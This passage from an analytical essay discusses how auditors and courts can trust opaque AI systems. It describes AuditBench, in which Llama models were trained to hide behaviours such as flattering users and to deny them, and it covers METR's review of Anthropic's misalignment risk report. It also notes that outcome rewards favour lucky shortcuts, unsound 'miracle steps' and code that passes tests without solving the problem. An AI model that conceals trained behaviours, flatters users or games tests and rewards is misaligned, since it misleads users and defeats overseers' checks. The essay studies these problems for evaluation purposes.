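Liu and Yang also had the auditor write a formula that imitates each model. These formulas matched the models' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.976. For two neural networks, giving the auditor the parameters raised the R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. But the formulas typically had 128 terms, and a close match doesn't mean the model uses those terms. Some of the models, for example, were collections of decision trees, which predict through a long series of yes-or-no questions. A good imitation lets an auditor predict the outputs, but it doesn't justify credit for method.

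Language models accept a far greater variety of inputs, which makes hidden behaviours harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

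| What the agent could use | Type of access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many passages for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
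| Chat, plus altering internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three prompting techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The gain came from trying many varied prompts, which any auditor with enough queries can do. However, some of these techniques need more control over the text than an ordinary chat window offers, so "black-box access" can mean quite different degrees of control.

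White-box tools helped somewhat with models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents describing the behaviour, using the weaker of their two methods to prevent admissions. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone, but the best black-box technique reached 86.6%. White-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

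These results are evidence that more access doesn't automatically produce a better audit, but they are weaker evidence about what white-box access could achieve. The agent always had ordinary chat as well, so an extra tool can't have reduced the information it had. If its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, it must have used the tool badly or wasted effort on it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or saw the right evidence and drew no conclusion from it. A more capable auditor might do better with the same access.

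The averages also hide differences between behaviours. Giving the agent records of test conversations slightly lowered its overall success, but it detected a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with the records, compared with 17 using chat alone. The records reduced successful detections of a concern with animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect therefore has good reason to use several techniques.

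### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

Auditors sometimes examine a developer's argument instead of the system itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that a system's developers did not intend, and rated it as low. Its argument included the claims that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm.

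In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

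Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's methods would lead it to report a low risk 90% of the time if the risk were low and 75% of the time if it were high. Learning the report's conclusion would then multiply a reader's odds that the risk is low by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Someone with separate grounds for thinking the models couldn't do catastrophic harm could still be fairly confident that the risk was low, but mostly because of those grounds.

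How long a conclusion of low risk holds depends on the reasons for it. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, a more capable next model may change that. Good evidence that Anthropic's training produces well-aligned models might have still applied to a new model trained in the same way.

An outside auditor may also struggle to establish that a system's capabilities are limited. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an interface on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its capabilities without harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

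More access can give an auditor stronger evidence for its conclusions without giving the public that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports its conclusions, so they have to rely largely on METR's judgment and independence.

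Auditing a system from outside is harder when auditors have no established methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the existing tests. A financial auditor's signature can be useful to someone who never sees the accounts, because accountants broadly agree on what the auditor should have checked.

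## When is a reliable answer not enough by itself?

Suppose an auditor certifies that the photograph system dates 99% of the neighbouring county's pictures correctly. That is accurate enough for labelling pictures in a reading room. But if a court uses one of the dates to decide who owns a field, the losing side may reasonably ask why the system dated the picture to 1926, and the certificate doesn't include the reason. The system's developers also have reason to care about its method if they reward correct dates in further training, because that training strengthens whatever produced them.

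### Medicine that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and the reason it helps is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better. Defenders of accurate black boxes in medicine argue that much medical knowledge is like this, so a rule against methods that nobody can explain would also exclude many ordinary treatments.

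Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may therefore harm patients. Suppose 100 of the people screened for a cancer have it. If a black box finds 95 of them and a simpler model finds 90, using the simpler model means missing five more cancers. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to critics who call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer such systems even to more accurate black boxes. This preference matters because a system can't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

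In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people follow how it reaches a prediction. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, these models often predict about as well as complex ones. For example, COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about a person. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

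The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If the people filling in the COMPAS survey get each of 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, independently, the share of surveys with at least one error is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

Rudin would ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless whoever deploys one can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would exclude black boxes from almost all such decisions. That may be partly because nobody can try every possible interpretable model, which makes the proof very hard to give. A fairer rule might require a hospital to seriously try to build an interpretable model, and to use the black box only if it does clearly better on the hospital's own patients. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, so black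 boxes will probably meet that standard more often on scans than on tabular data.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care could have sent those patients home. Caruana's team preferred less accurate models that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma.

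Defenders of black boxes rightly point out that the network was accurate about deaths under normal care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who should get that care. But someone first has to notice that the two uses differ. Further tests on hospital records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the predictions were correct for those patients. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as protective would probably have been suspicious at once.

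Rudin is more sceptical of explanations added to a black box afterwards, usually by building a simpler model that imitates it. The imitation might predict that a person will reoffend "because they are black", even though the original uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. An evaluator can measure the gain in accuracy by comparing the teams' results with and without the explanations. Justifying a decision depends on the explanation being faithful, because a doctor can't justify it by giving the patient a false reason.

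### From a justified belief to a decision

A doctor who is justified in believing a system's output still has to decide what to do. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism for medical AI, but they argue that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups might say they are putting safety first.

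A simple calculation shows how they can agree about the risk and still disagree about the treatment. Suppose a doctor thinks that waiting with a baby who will develop sepsis is k times as bad as giving antibiotics to a baby who won't. She should treat the baby if the risk is above

1 / (1 + k)

She should treat at any risk above 10% if k is 9, but only above 25% if k is 3. With a reliable estimate of 20%, she should therefore treat in the first case and wait in the second. Making the algorithm more transparent wouldn't settle which value of k is right.

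Patients' values matter too. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life may give bad advice to someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma point out that the problem is the lack of choice, not opacity. They want systems to list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. The doctor has to be able to explain what each option would mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm works.

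They also think that doctors can be responsible for using systems they don't fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can usually find out why a scanner produced a bad image, but perhaps nobody can explain a neural network's wrong diagnosis. Doctors can still be responsible for choosing a well-tested system and for noticing when a patient is unlike those in the tests.

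### Evidence that nobody can cross-examine

Courts have to consider both whether evidence is reliable and whether the other side has a fair chance to challenge it. In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side presenting an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system has to meet the same standard.

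But a party may present an AI system's output without an expert. In an article abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example in its May report of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

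The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it released for public comment in August 2025, which Law360 quotes, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's May 2026 redraft covers only artificial intelligence. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

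Under a note to the redraft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Under the draft, a good record can therefore replace an explanation of how the system reached its result, provided that the tests resemble the case at hand.

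Under the note, judges should also consider whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why the system works, and whether independent evaluators can access it. This is partly because a lawyer can ask a human expert about an assumption or an earlier mistake, but can't cross-examine an AI system in the same way. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

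Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. Some commenters said there was no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to put the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, sent the rule back for further study in June. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

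### Challenging one decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can contest the decision, express their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not be able to pay. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. A plausible explanation is therefore not enough if it doesn't accurately describe what the agency did. A complex formula or a description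 of every step isn't enough either, because most people couldn't use it. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how different data about them would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* examines whether such explanations help people challenge decisions.

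Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from showing that a model is sound in general. Developers and institutions have to show general soundness, which requires experts, a track record and evidence of fairness across everyone the model judges. A person contesting a decision only has to show a serious possibility of error in that one case, which should be enough to trigger a review. Advice on how to succeed next time serves another purpose. An employer might truthfully tell a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview, even if being a man would also have got her one.

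In one example, a hospital's model that is 95% accurate predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that he is probably among the 5% of people the model gets wrong. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may be right for a different reason. It therefore makes sense for his argument to trigger a review but not to reverse the result automatically.

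A counterfactual explanation is less useful when the model has the wrong data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because a clerk recorded her debts incorrectly. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a lower debt-to-income ratio, she may realise that her real ratio is already low enough. But if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which may also be true, she won't discover the mistake. It would be simpler to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

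Discrimination can be harder to detect. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. If the law forbids the model to use ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check. The institution may also choose an explanation that hides the problem. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask a limited number of their own questions about how the result would change, with help from a trained case worker. They suggest a limit because unlimited questions could reveal private information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. They accept that their proposal would be expensive and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

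Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that people should rely on an output only if they can inspect, question and contest it. This seems too strong as a condition for belief. The system's 50 correct dates give the archivist a good reason to believe the next one, even if she can't question the system about it. The requirement is more plausible when an institution uses an output against someone, because that person didn't choose the system and would be harmed by an error.

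### When credit is also a reward

In training, unlike in the examples so far, the evaluator's verdict changes the system. Developers often improve a language model by having it attempt a problem several times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score can depend only on the final answer (outcome reward) or on the reasoning the model writes (process reward).

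Outcome reward can strengthen a bad method that happens to work on the training problems. Suppose a model sometimes derives its answers and sometimes checks a few cases and assumes the pattern continues. If derivation solves 50% of the training problems and pattern-spotting solves 60%, outcome reward will favour pattern-spotting. This will cause errors when a pattern breaks down. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for 40.

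In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The models gave the right answer to 117 of 146 competition problems, or 80.1%. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning and judged it sound in only 49.6% of the solutions with right answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

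These results don't show that outcome reward caused the bad reasoning, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare the models with similar ones trained differently. They also used a strict standard, counting a whole solution as unsound if it had a single invalid step. Newer models have improved, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Rewarding the derivation

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 mathematics problems. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other received a score for its whole solution, based on a rubric specific to each problem.

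Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, wrote the rubrics. They required solutions to justify each step and check any conditions, but were meant to accept any valid approach. Gemini also scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a second small model to imitate those scores and provide the rewards.

The researchers tested both versions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They first counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt reached the right answer, then recounted, requiring Gemini to also judge that attempt's reasoning sound. They also counted the kinds of flaw in solutions that reached the right answer. One such flaw, a "miracle step", is a jump to a correct result that the earlier steps don't support.

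| Result | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME problems with at least one right answer | About 58% | About 84% |
| AIME problems with at least one right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Failures to check a necessary condition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rubric version therefore did better even when only the answer counted. It made a larger number of harmless errors, which Mang and colleagues attribute to its longer derivations. They also found evidence that miracle steps come partly from memory. When they made the outcome-trained model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had used miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems on which its reasoning had other flaws.

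The AIME percentages say little about how reliable a single answer is, because a model needed only one success in 1,024 attempts.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding reasoning. Through the rubrics, the rubric version received information from Gemini, a much stronger model, while the outcome version learned only whether its answers were right. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini. Gemini also judged the final solutions, so the rubric version may have learned to write in a way that Gemini rates highly. This is less likely because they found that Gemini's judgments agreed well with those of human experts and showed no bias towards the rubric version.

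### The case for rewarding answers

Outcome reward is easy to compute, because a simple program can compare two numbers. It is also hard to earn by guessing when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has only a 0.1% chance of earning the reward. Outcome reward is less reliable for multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess, and for code, which a model can write to pass particular tests without solving the general problem.

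Rewarding only answers also lets a system find methods that people don't know or wouldn't think to teach. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A rubric that required carrying would have penalised this method even when the sums were right. Mang and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting any valid approach, but they concede that their scoring model, which stays fixed during training, may undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning.

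A process reward also scores only what the model writes. If the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, training may improve the explanation without changing the method. The judge can also misjudge the writing. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges tend to favour long answers and particular styles, and can overlook logical errors. In the rubric experiment, 17.6% of the solutions with a perfect score of 10 reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

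In mathematics, developers can avoid some of these problems by making the derivation part of the answer. If they reward a model for a formal proof that Lean accepts, the reward depends on whether every step is valid, not on how persuasive the prose is. The proof still doesn't show how the model found it, but any method that reliably produces valid proofs of the right statements is worth strengthening.

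No one can formally prove a photograph's date, but developers can choose training examples on which a bad method fails. If they reward the archivist's system for correctly dating prints with shelf-marks, it may learn to read the shelf-marks. Painting out the marks first means it can earn the reward only by using something else in the picture.
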